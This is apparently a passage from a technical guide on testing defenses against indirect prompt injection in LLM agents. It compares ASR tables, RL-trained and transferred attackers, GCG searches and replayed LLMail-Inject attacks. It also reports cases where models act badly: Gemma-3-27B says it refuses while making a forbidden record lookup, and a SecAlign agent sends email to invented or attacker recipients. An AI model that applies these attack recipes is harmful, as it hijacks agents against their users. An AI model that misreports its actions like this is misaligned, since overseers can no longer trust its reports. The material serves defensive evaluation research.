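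CounterSteer did stop the model from quoting the injected instruction in that second test, reducing the number of cases from 7 of 24 to none. This is encouraging but hard to reconcile with the parameter results, where the model evidently still quotes a false value and adopts it. Perhaps steering prevents the model from obeying a command to repeat something, but not from quoting a mild correction that seems relevant to the task. Russinovich leaves the question open and proposes testing injections whose content stands out more but that don't add claims of authority.

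## Trying attacks built on other models

A tester who uses the target model's outputs to search for attacks needs many attempts, which a real attacker may not get. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues warn in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) that the provider may notice the failed injections and ban the account. An attacker with few attempts can build the attack on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. Chen, Zhang and Tramer study this case in *Learning to Inject* (2026), optimizing texts offline on stand-in models and tasks before trying them on the target.

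Attacks borrowed from other models can also show that a direct attack on the defense was too weak. A direct attacker could always send the borrowed text too, so the best possible direct attack is at least as strong as the best borrowed one. If a borrowed attack does better in a test, the direct attack has missed something that works. This happened in image research with stochastic activation pruning. With text, the cause may be gradient masking, but the direct attacker may also have had too few successes to learn from.

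### How RL-Hammer trains an attacker

Wen and colleagues' RL-Hammer trains one language model to write injections against another. The attacker model receives a goal, such as unlocking the user's front door, and writes an injection. Software places the injection in a tool result and runs the target model on it. In the basic version, the attacker gets a reward of 1 if the target carries out the goal and 0 if it doesn't.

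The attacker writes eight injections for each goal, and training compares them with one another. An injection with reward r gets the advantage

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training then makes injections with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If only one of the eight injections succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful injection gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failed one gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal.

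A strong defense worsens the problem of sparse reward. Wen and colleagues found that an attacker trained only on a robust model hardly ever earned a reward, while one trained first on an easy model became too specialized to succeed elsewhere. They therefore train against both at once. With equal weights, an injection earns 0.5 for beating one of the two targets and 1 for beating both. They hope that attacks that work on the easy target will occasionally work on the robust one too, giving the attacker successes to learn from.

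Shilov and colleagues used this method to test their attention gates. They trained the attacker, a small open model called Llama-3.1-8B, on 310 of InjecAgent's direct-harm cases and kept another 100 for the test.

### The grid of attackers and targets

They trained four attackers, each against a different main target. Three of these were versions of GPT-OSS-20B: undefended, with SecAlign, and with attention gates. The fourth was GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model from OpenAI. The easy target was always the undefended GPT-OSS-20B, set to reason only briefly. Then they tried every attacker on every main target, averaging five runs on the same 100 test cases:

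| Attacker trained against | Success in training | Undefended | SecAlign | Gates | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.7% | 95.0% | 27.2% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| SecAlign | 80.2% | 97.2% | 85.2% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| Gates | 3.2% | 89.0% | 45.6% | 2.6% | 5.6% |
| Luna | 40.2% | 86.8% | 31.0% | 1.6% | 36.0% |

Each row shows how widely one attacker's injections work, and the highest number in each column shows how vulnerable that target is. Each column includes one attacker trained directly on that target. This direct attack is by far the strongest against SecAlign and Luna, and about as strong as the best attack against the undefended model. Against the gates, however, the attacker trained on SecAlign succeeded in 10% of cases, while the one trained on the gates themselves succeeded in only about 3%.

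The training column suggests why, and Shilov and colleagues give the same explanation. At a success rate of 3.2%, and assuming independent attempts, about 77% of the groups of eight injections would contain no success against the gates. The attacker beat the easy target 98.4% of the time, so all eight injections usually earned the same reward there too. In roughly two-thirds of the groups, then, every injection would have earned the same total reward, and the attacker would have learned nothing from them. By contrast, the attacker trained on SecAlign got regular feedback from a defended model, and some of what it learned also worked on the gates.

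It is less clear what the SecAlign attacker learned. In two matched examples from Shilov and colleagues, its injections are long and repetitive (3,472 and 4,622 characters), while the gates attacker's are about 1,300 characters each. Repetition could help against gates, since extra tokens can offset the lower weight on each one, but two examples aren't enough to establish that.

On Llama-3.3-70B, the attacker trained directly on the gated model had a 0.0% success rate during training, so it had practically nothing to learn from. It also scored zero on the test. The reported 1% success rate against the gates again comes from the attacker trained on SecAlign.

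### What the 10% means

For GPT-OSS-20B, Shilov and colleagues rightly use the highest figure in each column as the headline result (97%, 85% and 10%). If they had reported only direct attacks, the gates would have scored 3%.

Still, the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. SecAlign's 85% comes from an attacker that trained successfully against SecAlign. The attacker trained against the gates hardly learned, so the 10% comes from one trained without them and is a lower bound on what this kind of attacker could achieve. The comparison does show that the gates are harder to attack with this recipe and budget, since making successes rare is part of what a good defense does, but it doesn't show how they would fare against an attacker that had learned to attack them effectively. A gradient attack with access to the weights broke 90% of the same cases.

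Better training can overcome sparse reward, at least against SecAlign. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, attacked Meta-SecAlign-8B on 13 sets of question-answering, retrieval and long-document tasks. These are the average success rates per attempt:

| Training method | Success |
|---|---|
| Basic reinforcement learning | 5% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% |
| PISmith | 87% |
| PISmith without the variety bonus | 9% |
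| PISmith without extra weight on rare successes | 57% |

In their account, basic training stalls because the attacker copies the few injections that happened to work, its output becomes uniform, and it stops finding new ones. PISmith rewards variety when successes are rare. It also multiplies the advantage of each rare success so that the many failures don't outweigh it. *Learning to Inject* instead adds a graded reward, based on a second model's comparison of each new injection with the best one so far.

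A tester who had stopped at basic reinforcement learning would have concluded that attacks on Meta-SecAlign-8B succeed 5% of the time. We don't know whether PISmith would work as well against the gates. On InjecAgent, the benchmark used for the gates, RL-Hammer succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-8B 98% of the time, so PISmith had almost no room to improve on RL-Hammer.

An attacker's success also depends on luck in training. Shilov and colleagues trained two attackers on the SecAlign version of Llama-3.3-70B, with success rates of 53.6% and 87.2% during training. Each figure in the grid comes from five test runs of a single trained attacker. A second attacker trained on the gates might have done noticeably better or worse than the first.

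### With less reasoning, the direct attack wins

GPT-OSS-20B has a setting for how much it reasons before it acts. The grid above used medium effort. Shilov and colleagues also trained attackers against the three versions at low effort, and this changed the order:

| Attacker trained at low effort against | Success in training | Gates, low effort | Gates, medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 11% | 0% |
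| SecAlign | 95% | 26% | 9% |
| Gates | 40% | 36% | 4% |

At low effort, the attacker trained on the gates succeeded in 40% of its training attempts, compared with 3.2% at medium effort. After training, it was the strongest attacker against the gates at low effort, succeeding in 36% of attempts. These results are consistent with sparse reward having held back the medium-effort attacker, but they don't prove it, because lower effort also makes the model itself easier to hijack and no experiment changed the amount of reward alone.

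An operator may well choose low effort to save time and money, and the relevant attack success rate for the gates is then 36% rather than 10%. The gates still did better than SecAlign, which the best attacker beat 82% of the time at low effort.

### Commercial models

Shilov and colleagues also sent injections from the three low-effort attackers to models that none of them had trained on. Each attacker wrote one fixed set of 100 injections, and each set ran once. These are some of the results, at medium effort where the model has such a setting:

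| Target | Undefended source | SecAlign source | Gates source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 91% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 43% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The high figures show that an attacker with a copy of a 20-billion-parameter open model can hijack some commercial models without practicing on them. Most of these commercial models are small or old, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest ones on sale.

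The low success rates are much harder to interpret, and Shilov and colleagues warn against treating them as evidence of robustness. For example, no attacker built on a version of GPT-OSS-20B beat Luna more than 6% of the time at medium effort, but the attacker trained on Luna reached 36%. Wen and colleagues found a larger gap for GPT-5, where attacks built on other models succeeded at most 1% of the time and an attacker trained on GPT-5 together with its smaller version succeeded 72% of the time.

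A 0% attack success rate can also depend on the model's reasoning effort. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite resisted every injection at medium effort, but at low effort one set of injections succeeded 45% of the time. More reasoning isn't always safer, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was more vulnerable to all three attackers at medium effort than at low effort.

### Attacking a rebuilt copy of CounterSteer

To attack CounterSteer on GPT-OSS-20B without its exact parameters, Russinovich used the rebuilt copy whose steering vectors nearly matched the deployed ones (cosine similarity 0.974 to 0.977). GCG, a gradient-based search, optimized suffixes for a tool hijack using gradients computed through this copy.

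None of the 12 optimized injections beat the deployed defense, but none beat the rebuilt copy either. The test is therefore weak evidence on whether an attack that did beat a copy would also beat the deployed defense. With no defense, the same injections succeeded in 5 of 12 cases, about the same rate as plain injections in Russinovich's larger white-box test, so the search may have added nothing.

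Four of the 16 cases Russinovich had planned didn't finish. The suffixes from the smaller test on the undefended model had worked there in 5 of 8 cases, so this time there were at least some working attacks to transfer. With CounterSteer on, they worked in 0 of 8, but the 95% interval for that rate runs up to 32%.

The copy was also about as close to the original as possible, because it used the same samples and took the scale of the dose directly from the released files. Russinovich never ran an attack through the less similar vector fitted to more samples, so transfer from a rougher copy is untested. Such a test would matter most to an operator who keeps the fitted vector private.

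### Replaying attacks that people wrote

LLMail-Inject, the public challenge to hijack an email assistant, collected 461,640 submissions. They included 2,018 different texts that succeeded completely against defenses that included injection detectors, Spotlighting and a language model acting as judge. Russinovich replayed these texts on GPT-OSS-20B in a reconstruction of the challenge, making 2,052 cases in total because some texts had beaten more than one level.

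CounterSteer reduced the number of successful attacks from 128 of the 2,052 (6.2%) to zero. Russinovich replayed 1,537 of the cases on Qwen3-30B, where CounterSteer reduced successes from 117 to zero.

The size of the collection makes this result look stronger than it is. About 94% of the 2,052 attacks failed on GPT-OSS-20B with no added defense, so only the 128 that worked can show whether CounterSteer helps. None of those 128 succeeded against CounterSteer, but with a sample that small, the 95% interval for the attack success rate goes up to 2.9%, compared with 0.2% when all 2,052 are counted.

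Such poor transfer is normal. In the original challenge, teams sometimes submitted the same text against two models with the same defense. Text that worked on one model worked on the other only 14.3% of the time (44 of 307). The replay also kept the challenge's warnings to the model about injected instructions. When Russinovich removed them in a 256-case test, the attacks' success rate against the undefended model rose from 7.0% to 25.4%, so a replay without the warnings would have given CounterSteer a harder test.

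The successful attacks were also much alike. Between 90% and 97% imitated the format of a conversation, with fake turns or forged tool calls. Texts disguised to get past a detector were common in the collection but worked only about 0.4% of the time. Russinovich points out that CounterSteer's direction targets this confusion about who is speaking, so the replay is stronger evidence about that family of attacks than about injections in general. The replay doesn't cover parameter manipulation, because the contestants' goal was to make the assistant send an email that nobody had asked for.

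Replaying these texts is a good way to find failures because each successful attack exposes a real weakness. The texts also reflect far more human effort than most testers could put in, and anyone can rerun them after changing a defense. But the contestants wrote them against other defenses and can't revise them after seeing CounterSteer stop them. The replay is therefore a transfer attack, even though the texts were adaptive when written. CounterSteer stopped all 128 texts, but a simple search over wordings still beat it in most parameter-manipulation cases.

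### Choosing sources and reporting the result

The undefended version of a model is often a poor source of attacks to borrow. In Wen and colleagues' tests, an attacker trained only on undefended Llama-3.1-8B succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-70B 2% of the time. Training it on Meta-SecAlign-8B as well, a smaller model with the same defense, raised this to 99%. An attacker trained on GPT-4o, which comes from a different developer, reached 70%. Testers should therefore include attacks built on the same model with other defenses, on a smaller model with the same defense, and on at least one unrelated model that resists simple attacks.

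The low-effort run suggests that attacks could also come from a weaker setting of the defense itself. Most internal defenses have an adjustable strength, such as CounterSteer's dose. An attacker could train at a low dose, where successes are common, and keep training as the tester raises the dose.

Before trying an attack on the target, the tester should confirm that it works on the model it was built on. If it doesn't, as with the rebuilt copy of CounterSteer, the tester should report a failed search rather than a failed transfer. For trained attackers, the tester should report the success rate in training next to the test result. A reader could easily take the direct attacker's 2.6% success rate in testing as proof of a strong defense without knowing that its rate in training was only 3.2%.

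When a borrowed attack beats the direct one, the tester should use it as a new starting point. If attempts were independent, an attacker that succeeds 10% of the time would get at least one success in about 57% of its groups of eight, compared with 23% for an attacker that succeeds 3.2% of the time. This only works if the borrowed attacker already has some success. When Wen and colleagues took an attacker from an easy model and continued training it on GPT-4o, its reward stayed near zero.

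The headline figure should be the highest success rate against the defense, wherever the attack came from, with the direct result beside it. This rate can still understate the risk, because a real attacker can send injections from several sources. If the four attackers in the grid beat the gates on entirely different cases, together they would succeed on about 19% of cases instead of 10%. Testers can report the combined rate exactly if they keep the result for each case.

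## Checking that the agent still works and that successes are counted correctly

A low attack success rate can come from a broken agent or from the way the tester counts successes. In one test of SecAlign, the same 100 outputs give an attack success rate of 1% or 20%, depending on how the tester treats outputs that the software couldn't use.

### ASIDE stopped calling tools

Shilov and colleagues trained a version of GPT-OSS-20B with ASIDE, which rotates the embeddings of untrusted text. No attack in AgentDojo, AgentDyn, LLMail-Inject or the web-browsing benchmark WASP succeeded against it. But without attacks, the agent completed none of AgentDyn's 60 tasks and only 9 of AgentDojo's 95, compared with 63 for the undefended model.

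In 79 of the 95 tasks, the agent never got a tool result. When a user asked it to do everything on an online to-do list, it wrote that it was fetching the list, then stopped. In another task, it read a bill, then wrote something resembling a tool call in its answer, where the software didn't run it.

A test on single exchanges would not have revealed the problem. On SEP, the same model's utility was 89.6% with the defense, close to the 93.0% without it, and its attack success rate fell from 71.3% to 8.7%.

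The rotation seems to be the cause. With a lighter form of fine-tuning, the model completed 64.2% of AgentDojo tasks without the rotation and 8.4% with it. Shilov and colleagues had to adapt ASIDE to a reasoning model, which its developers hadn't designed it for, so it may do better with other kinds of models. But they tried eight versions, and none completed more than 10.5% of the tasks. Three of the researchers had helped develop ASIDE, so they had little reason to make it look bad.

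SecAlign can break an agent in the same way. When Shilov and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign at the highest learning rate they tried on that model, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was also 0%, but the agent completed only 6.3% of ordinary tasks.

### Solved examples and longer conversations

Less severe damage may appear only with certain kinds of prompt. Shilov and colleagues tested the models on standard exams: MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice, and GSM8K, which consists of arithmetic problems. They gave the exams with and without a few solved examples before the real question.

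| Model and test | Undefended | SecAlign | ASIDE | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU-Pro, no examples | 72.0% | 71.6% | 71.7% | 72.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU-Pro, 5 examples | 68.3% | 59.4% | 52.1% | 67.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU, 5 examples | 82.3% | 54.4% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU-Pro, no examples | 67.8% | 68.6% | not tested | 67.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU-Pro, 5 examples | 56.3% | 16.1% | not tested | 54.8% |
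| Llama-3.3-70B, GSM8K, 1 example | 93.7% | 2.0% | not tested | 93.2% |

Llama with SecAlign often answered one of the examples instead of the question. SecAlign's developers didn't see this problem in their own test because they had put each example in a separate turn of the conversation. In that format, the model scored 54.0% on MMLU-Pro instead of 16.1%.

Conversations with several turns caused similar errors. Shilov and colleagues wrote 100 three-turn conversations in which each turn had its own instruction and one turn also contained untrusted data. Undefended Llama followed 97% to 100% of the instructions, and the gated version followed about as many. SecAlign followed only 43% when the data came in the second turn. In one conversation, the user asked how to prepare the food named in the data, which was chocolate chip cookies. SecAlign had just discussed Thai food and gave a recipe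 for Pad Thai instead.

Shilov and colleagues suspect that SecAlign learned a shortcut from training on single exchanges, and they expect more varied data to help. The gates were trained on similar data but did not learn the shortcut.

However, the exams are an easy test for the gates because everything in the prompt except the template tokens counted as trusted, which left the gates little to act on. Only tasks that require the agent to read untrusted text can show how much the gates reduce its performance.

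### The gates' loss on AgentDyn

Here are the results for Llama-3.3-70B on such tasks, with benign utility first and ASR second:

| Benchmark | Undefended | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.7% / 23.1% | 67.0% / 2.1% | 58.5% / 0.9% |
| WASP | 66.5% / 7.6% | 62.7% / 2.4% | 62.2% / 1.4% |
| AgentDyn | 33.7% / 18.5% | 41.7% / 5.4% | 18.3% / 1.4% |

On AgentDyn, the gates reduced the share of tasks the agent completed by almost half, from 33.7% to 18.3%. The benchmark has 60 tasks, so this is a difference of about nine, and chance could explain part of it. But utility under attack fell by a similar amount, from 30.9% to 18.4% over 560 cases, although these cases reuse the same 60 tasks.

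The gates probably lowered the attack success rate on AgentDyn mostly by blocking attacks, not by making the agent less capable. If they had reduced the attacker's successes in the same proportion as the user's, the rate would have fallen from 18.5% to about 10%, but it fell to 1.4%.

CounterSteer, the steering defense, also reduced utility more on AgentDyn, whose tasks are harder and more open-ended than AgentDojo's. Russinovich found that GLM-4.5-Air with CounterSteer kept all its benign utility on AgentDojo but only 78.8% of it on AgentDyn. A developer who measures utility only on AgentDojo may therefore underestimate how much an internal defense reduces it.

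The loss of utility also depends on the training settings. Undefended GPT-OSS-20B had 58.3% benign utility on AgentDyn and an ASR of 38.2%. Gates trained at the lowest learning rate reduced these to 55.0% and 8.9%, and gates trained at the highest rate reduced them to 41.7% and 0.9%. Shilov and colleagues used the highest rate for their headline GPT-OSS-20B result, so the matching utility figures are the ones from that version.

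A defense can also make an agent take actions the user didn't request. On LLMail-Inject, SecAlign raised Llama's attack success rate from 2.1% to 12.7%. The user had asked only for a summary, but the agent called a tool in 30% of its runs, compared with 2.4% without SecAlign, often with invented recipients and sometimes with the attacker's. Utility under attack also rose, from 80.2% to 84.6%. The language model that judged the summaries accepted them even when they appeared inside an invented tool call.

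### CounterSteer's capability guard

Russinovich's CounterSteer recipe includes a check for inactive agents, called the capability guard. It requires that, when nobody is attacking, the defended agent fails to act no more often than the undefended agent. On one held-out set, steered GPT-OSS-20B failed to act in 11.5% of cases and the undefended model in 17.7%, so the defense passed.

The rule doesn't work when the undefended agent always acts, because then even one inactive case would exceed the limit. On one such set, the steered agent failed to act in 3 of 52 cases. Russinovich had not set a limit for this situation in advance and read the three outputs instead. The agent had got stuck in a loop in two of them and had not refused the user's task in any. But an agent stuck in a loop doesn't help the user either, so a limit fixed beforehand would have been better.

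The guard detects only inaction, so an agent can pass it by making useless tool calls. When searching for a dose, Russinovich therefore also required the agent to keep a minimum share of its benign utility, between 65% and 90% depending on the search.

Some of the defenses that Russinovich compared with CounterSteer on AgentDojo show why benign utility isn't enough either. These are the figures for GPT-OSS-20B, with benign utility relative to the undefended agent:

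| Defense | ASR | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% | 55.1% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 58.2% | 10.6% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5% | 100% | 31.1% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% | 71.6% |

PIGuard has the lowest attack success rate but leaves the agent unable to do much of its work. PromptGuard-2 doesn't reduce the agent's performance when there is no attack. During an attack, it deletes the whole poisoned message, including the information the task needs, so the agent completes fewer tasks than it would with no defense.

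### What random vectors can show

Using random vectors of the same size as CounterSteer's fitted vector shows how much of its protection comes from merely disturbing the model, but the random vectors' effects varied widely.

The most informative random vector reduced performance on unattacked cases by exactly as much as the fitted vector did, but it let through about 30 times as many attacks. With the random vector, the agent was inactive 1.19 times as often as it was with no defense and no attack, compared with 0.73 times as often with the fitted vector. The random vector would therefore have failed the guard.

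Russinovich tried too few random vectors to draw a firm statistical conclusion, and reports a p-value of 0.125. If the fitted vector beats all n random ones, the p-value is 1/(n + 1), the lowest possible, so a tester needs at least 19 random vectors to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Reasoning over text that the defense has edited

CounterSteer's accuracy loss of about 11 percentage points on multiple-choice questions inside a tool result depended on the position of the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 9 to 12 points when the correct answer was in any position after the first, but didn't fall when it came first.

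The model also followed formatting and similar instructions less often when they were inside a tool result (52.0%, down from 67.2%). This drop is harder to interpret because the defense is supposed to make the model less willing to follow instructions there.

Summaries are harder to score than exams because two good summaries can differ. In one set of web-page tasks, a language model compared the steered agent's work with the undefended agent's and judged 38.5% of the pairs equivalent. When the undefended agent ran again on the same prompts, 46.2% of its new answers matched its old ones. Across four sets of tasks, steering scored 7 to 9 percentage points below this repeat-run baseline, so it caused some real loss, but far less than one would infer from the 38.5% alone.

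### When most outputs are invalid

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer are unsound because they compare attack success rates for unlike things or rely on measurements that don't capture what they should. SecAlign's results on InjecAgent are a good example.

SecAlign's own test code reports an ASR of 0.5% for Meta-SecAlign-70B on that benchmark. The code uses a text format called ReAct, in which the agent writes a thought, an action and the action's input, and the software adds the result. A program then classifies the agent's next output as hijacked, resisted or invalid. Shilov and colleagues reran the test on 100 cases, with and without the reminder of the user's task that the code adds by default:

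| Model | Hijacked | Resisted | Invalid | ASR over all cases | ASR over valid cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, no reminder | 46 | 37 | 17 | 46% | 55.4% |
| Undefended, reminder | 10 | 65 | 25 | 10% | 13.3% |
| SecAlign, no reminder | 1 | 4 | 95 | 1% | 20% |
| SecAlign, reminder | 0 | 9 | 91 | 0% | 0% |

Neither ASR in the third row is a good estimate of the risk. The ASR over all cases is 1/100, or 1%, but this counts the 95 invalid outputs as resisted attacks. If the attack had in fact succeeded in all 95, the ASR would be 96%. Over valid cases, the ASR is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, but this is based on only five cases and has a 95% interval from 4% to 62%.

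SecAlign produced 921 invalid outputs across all the settings that Shilov and colleagues tried. In 690 of them, the model repeated the tool call it had already made and stopped, and in 179 it made up a tool result. By default, the code puts the whole prompt, including the tool definitions, in the role reserved for untrusted data. Moving the prompt to the user's role barely helped, and at least 90% of the outputs were still invalid.

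The table also shows that the reminder alone cut the undefended model's ASR from 46% to 10%. Anyone comparing SecAlign plus the reminder with a plain undefended model would credit SecAlign with the reminder's effect.

When Shilov and colleagues let the models call tools in their native format, the attack success rate was 16% for the undefended model and 5% for SecAlign. These rates are a more believable measure of SecAlign's effect on simple static attacks. Their scoring still counts a reply with no tool call as a resisted attack, including in the 10% success rate they report for attention gates under adaptive attack. For the gates, at least, inactivity is unlikely to be the main reason for the low rate, since gated GPT-OSS-20B completed 62% to 65% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, nearly as many as the undefended model.

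### Runs that end too early

Agents also need a token limit high enough to let them finish. Russinovich first ran AgentDojo with a limit of 768 tokens per turn, then raised it to 4,096. On the cases scored under both limits, the ASR of undefended GPT-OSS-20B rose from 36.0% to 46.5%. Nearly all of the increase came from runs that had hit the old limit, where the ASR rose from 15.6% to 51.1%. With CounterSteer, the ASR rose only from 6.8% to 7.9%.

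The short limit had therefore made CounterSteer look less useful than it was. It could just as easily make a defense look better than it is if that defense makes the agent write more. For example, AGRI's warnings led the agent to reread its material, which made the context about ten times longer. Under a short limit, a reasoning model may not reach its first tool call. With a 768-token limit, Qwen3-30B's benign utility was 41.1%, compared with 87.5% at the higher limit.

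Testers count unfinished runs in different ways. Shilov and colleagues stop a run that exceeds their token limits and count the user's task and the attack as failed, which lowers both utility and ASR. *pikit* (2026), a toolkit for testing injections, excludes timeouts and errors from the ASR. If 20 of 200 attacks succeed and 50 runs time out, the first rule gives an ASR of 10% and the second gives 13.3%.

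Sometimes the agent never reads the injection. *MetaPI* (2026) reports both a net ASR, over a fixed set of attacks, and an effective ASR, which excludes attacks confirmed not to have reached their place in the agent's input. If 12 of 100 attacks succeed and 40 never arrive, the net ASR is 12% and the effective ASR is 20%. Both are useful because a defense might prevent delivery by making the agent give up before it opens the email containing the injection. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) proposes a stricter safeguard against faulty tests: the software aborts a run if it can't find where the injection belongs.

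Missing runs can also distort averages. *INFUSE* (2026) benchmarks 19 models, but the rate for each task comes from 12 to 19 of them, partly because some attacks don't fit some tasks. A comparison between two defenses should use only cases that were run with both.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Some testers check the agent's actions with fixed rules, and others ask a language model to judge them. *COPEX* (2026) compares the two methods on the same six attacks. The measured attack success rate was higher with the language model judge than with the rules for all four models tested.

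A judge's mistakes matter most when the defense is good. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported rate is then

α × TPR + (1 − α) × FPR

If α is 2%, TPR is 90% and FPR is 5%, the judge would report a success rate of 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the successes it counted would be errors. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that such errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If the errors are independent, even an FPR of 1% would produce at least one false success in about 21% of cases after 24 attempts.

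Fixed rules can also count a failed attack as a success. Russinovich's search over 24 wordings seemed to break SecAlign in 1 of 18 parameter-manipulation cases. In that case, the model had quoted the poisoned text in an email that the user wanted, but had not adopted the attacker's value. Because there was only one apparent success, Russinovich could read the transcript and find the error.

An agent's own statements are unreliable evidence of what it did. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a user asked Gemma-3-27B to pull up a patient's record without an access request. The model replied that it couldn't, but the log contains the forbidden tool call in the same turn. This was a direct request rather than an injection, but a tester who searched the text for refusals would miss the call in either case. Counting ASIDE's unexecuted tool calls as successes would be the reverse error, so the tester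 has to check which calls the software ran.

The rule for counting successful attacks must also distinguish the attacker's action from the user's. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* checks both which tool the agent called and with what arguments, so a legitimate database query doesn't count as a successful attack just because the attacker wanted a query too.

Researchers also disagree on how often an attack has to work to count as a success. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, found that the attack success rate (ASR) can drop sharply when testers require success in repeated evaluations instead of one, because some prompts had passed by chance. Requiring repeated success is a sensible way to find reliable attacks, but it would understate the risk to the user of an email agent, since one successful theft is enough to cause harm.

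Another option is to calculate the ASR only over runs in which the agent completed the user's task, as *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) does in addition to its ordinary rate. This excludes broken agents, but it can leave very few runs. One combination of agent and model had a rate of 100% in one category, based on three runs. The measure also excludes attacks that stop the agent from finishing the user's task, although these are successes for the attacker too.

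### Separating delegated authority

Nine of the AgentDojo tasks that Russinovich used involve delegated authority, and they account for 36 of the 180 cases. The rates that Russinovich reports for GPT-OSS-20B correspond to these counts:

| Cases | Undefended | CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|
| All scored cases | 84 of 177 (47.5%) | 14 of 177 (7.9%) |
| Without delegated authority | 55 of 141 (39.0%) | 0 of 141 (0%) |
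| With delegated authority | 29 of 36 (81%) | 14 of 36 (39%) |

The 95% interval for 0 of 141 goes up to 2.7%.

In a separate comparison with 140 delegated cases, the attacker succeeded in 59 with no defense, 46 with Spotlighting, 21 with PromptGuard-2, 15 with CachePrune and none with CounterSteer. Leaving out the delegated cases therefore doesn't simply remove every attack that is hard to stop.

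The last row of the table matters to anyone whose users make such requests. CounterSteer roughly halved the number of successful attacks there, which is more than one might expect for attacks that Russinovich puts out of scope. Even so, 39% of the attacks succeeded. That figure is imprecise because the 36 cases come from only nine tasks, and one task can supply several successes. On GLM-4.5-Air, a single delegated task accounted for 7 of the 10 attacks that got past CounterSteer.

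### Figures to report together

A tester should report at least the figures below for one version of the defense and for the undefended model on the same cases. The examples are for CounterSteer on GPT-OSS-20B and come from AgentDojo unless the table names another test.

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Benign utility on tasks that require tools and untrusted text | 94.4% of the undefended model's |
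| Utility under attack | 73.9%, compared with 62.5% undefended |
| Share of cases in which the agent takes no action | 0% to 11.5% on four single-turn sets, compared with 0% to 17.7% undefended and unattacked |
| Successful attacks, failed attacks and runs without a usable result | 14, 163 and 3 |
| ASR with and without delegated authority | 14 of 36 and 0 of 141 |
| Scoring rule, output limit and tries per case | AgentDojo's own programs, 4,096 tokens per turn, one static attack |

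## Judging a published robustness claim

A developer can report every figure accurately and still claim too much. Rennervate, a defense published at the security conference NDSS in 2026, is a good example to assess in detail because its developers tested it with gradient-based attacks and report that it withstood them.

### Rennervate and its white-box test

Rennervate, the defense in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025), uses the model's attention to find injected text and delete it. It records the attention from each of the first 32 answer tokens to each email token. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, this gives 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 numbers per email token. A small trained network uses these numbers to score each email token as clean or injected. Rennervate averages the scores over five neighboring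 tokens and reports an attack if more than five tokens in a row look injected. It then removes the flagged tokens, and the model answers from the remaining text.

Rennervate reads the model's attention but edits its input, so strictly speaking it is a filter, not an internal-modulation defense. Much as with ICON, an attacker who knows about the defense must hijack the model while its attention still looks normal.

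On five older models, Rennervate reduced the success rate of static attacks from between 61% and 86% to 0.2% or less. Zhong and colleagues then assumed an attacker with gradients through the whole system. They ran GCG on Llama-2-7B for 500 steps and added a second term to its loss, which falls as the detector's scores for the injected text move toward "clean". A successful suffix therefore has to make the model obey and the detector miss the attack. The table shows attack success rates on their own dataset and four standard language tasks:

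| | Own dataset | Duplicate sentences | Grammar correction | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 98.5% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 98% | 93% |
| Rennervate, ordinary GCG | 2.5% | 0.5% | 7% | 0% | 1% |
| Rennervate, GCG with the extra term | 3% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 5% |

The first row is a strong control, since the search nearly always works when there is no defense. But the extra term hardly helped the attacker, raising the average success rate from 2.2% to 2.4%. Perhaps no suffix can hide these injections from the detector, or perhaps the search used the detector's gradient poorly. A plot of the detector's loss during the search would help distinguish these explanations, which success rates alone can't do.

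The choice of model matters too. Zhong and colleagues ran the gradient attack only on Llama-2-7B, not on Llama-3-8B, the model on which Rennervate did worst. They also ran two black-box searches, PAIR and TAP, in which one language model rewrites the injection and another judges the result. With at most 20 queries for PAIR and 70 for TAP, neither search succeeded on Llama-2-7B, but on Llama-3-8B PAIR succeeded in 19 of 100 cases and TAP in 9.

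Simple attacks that required no knowledge of the defense could do even better on unfamiliar material. When the user asked whether two sentences meant the same thing and the injection asked for a sentiment analysis, the detector missed 35.3% of the attacks on Llama-3-8B, and 23.9% succeeded. That success rate is higher than any adaptive result in the paper.

The text left after cleaning was sometimes of little use. Zhong and colleagues had a language model compare answers based on the cleaned text with answers based on the original, so a 50% win rate would mean no loss. Answers based on the cleaned text won 44% to 47% of the time on their own dataset, but only 2% to 17% of the time when the user's task was grammar correction, where wrongly deleting one token can spoil the answer. None of these tasks involved tools.

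### Six defenses side by side

The table compares Rennervate with five other defenses. Percentages are attack success rates except in the utility row. A dash means that no result is known, though someone may have run the test.

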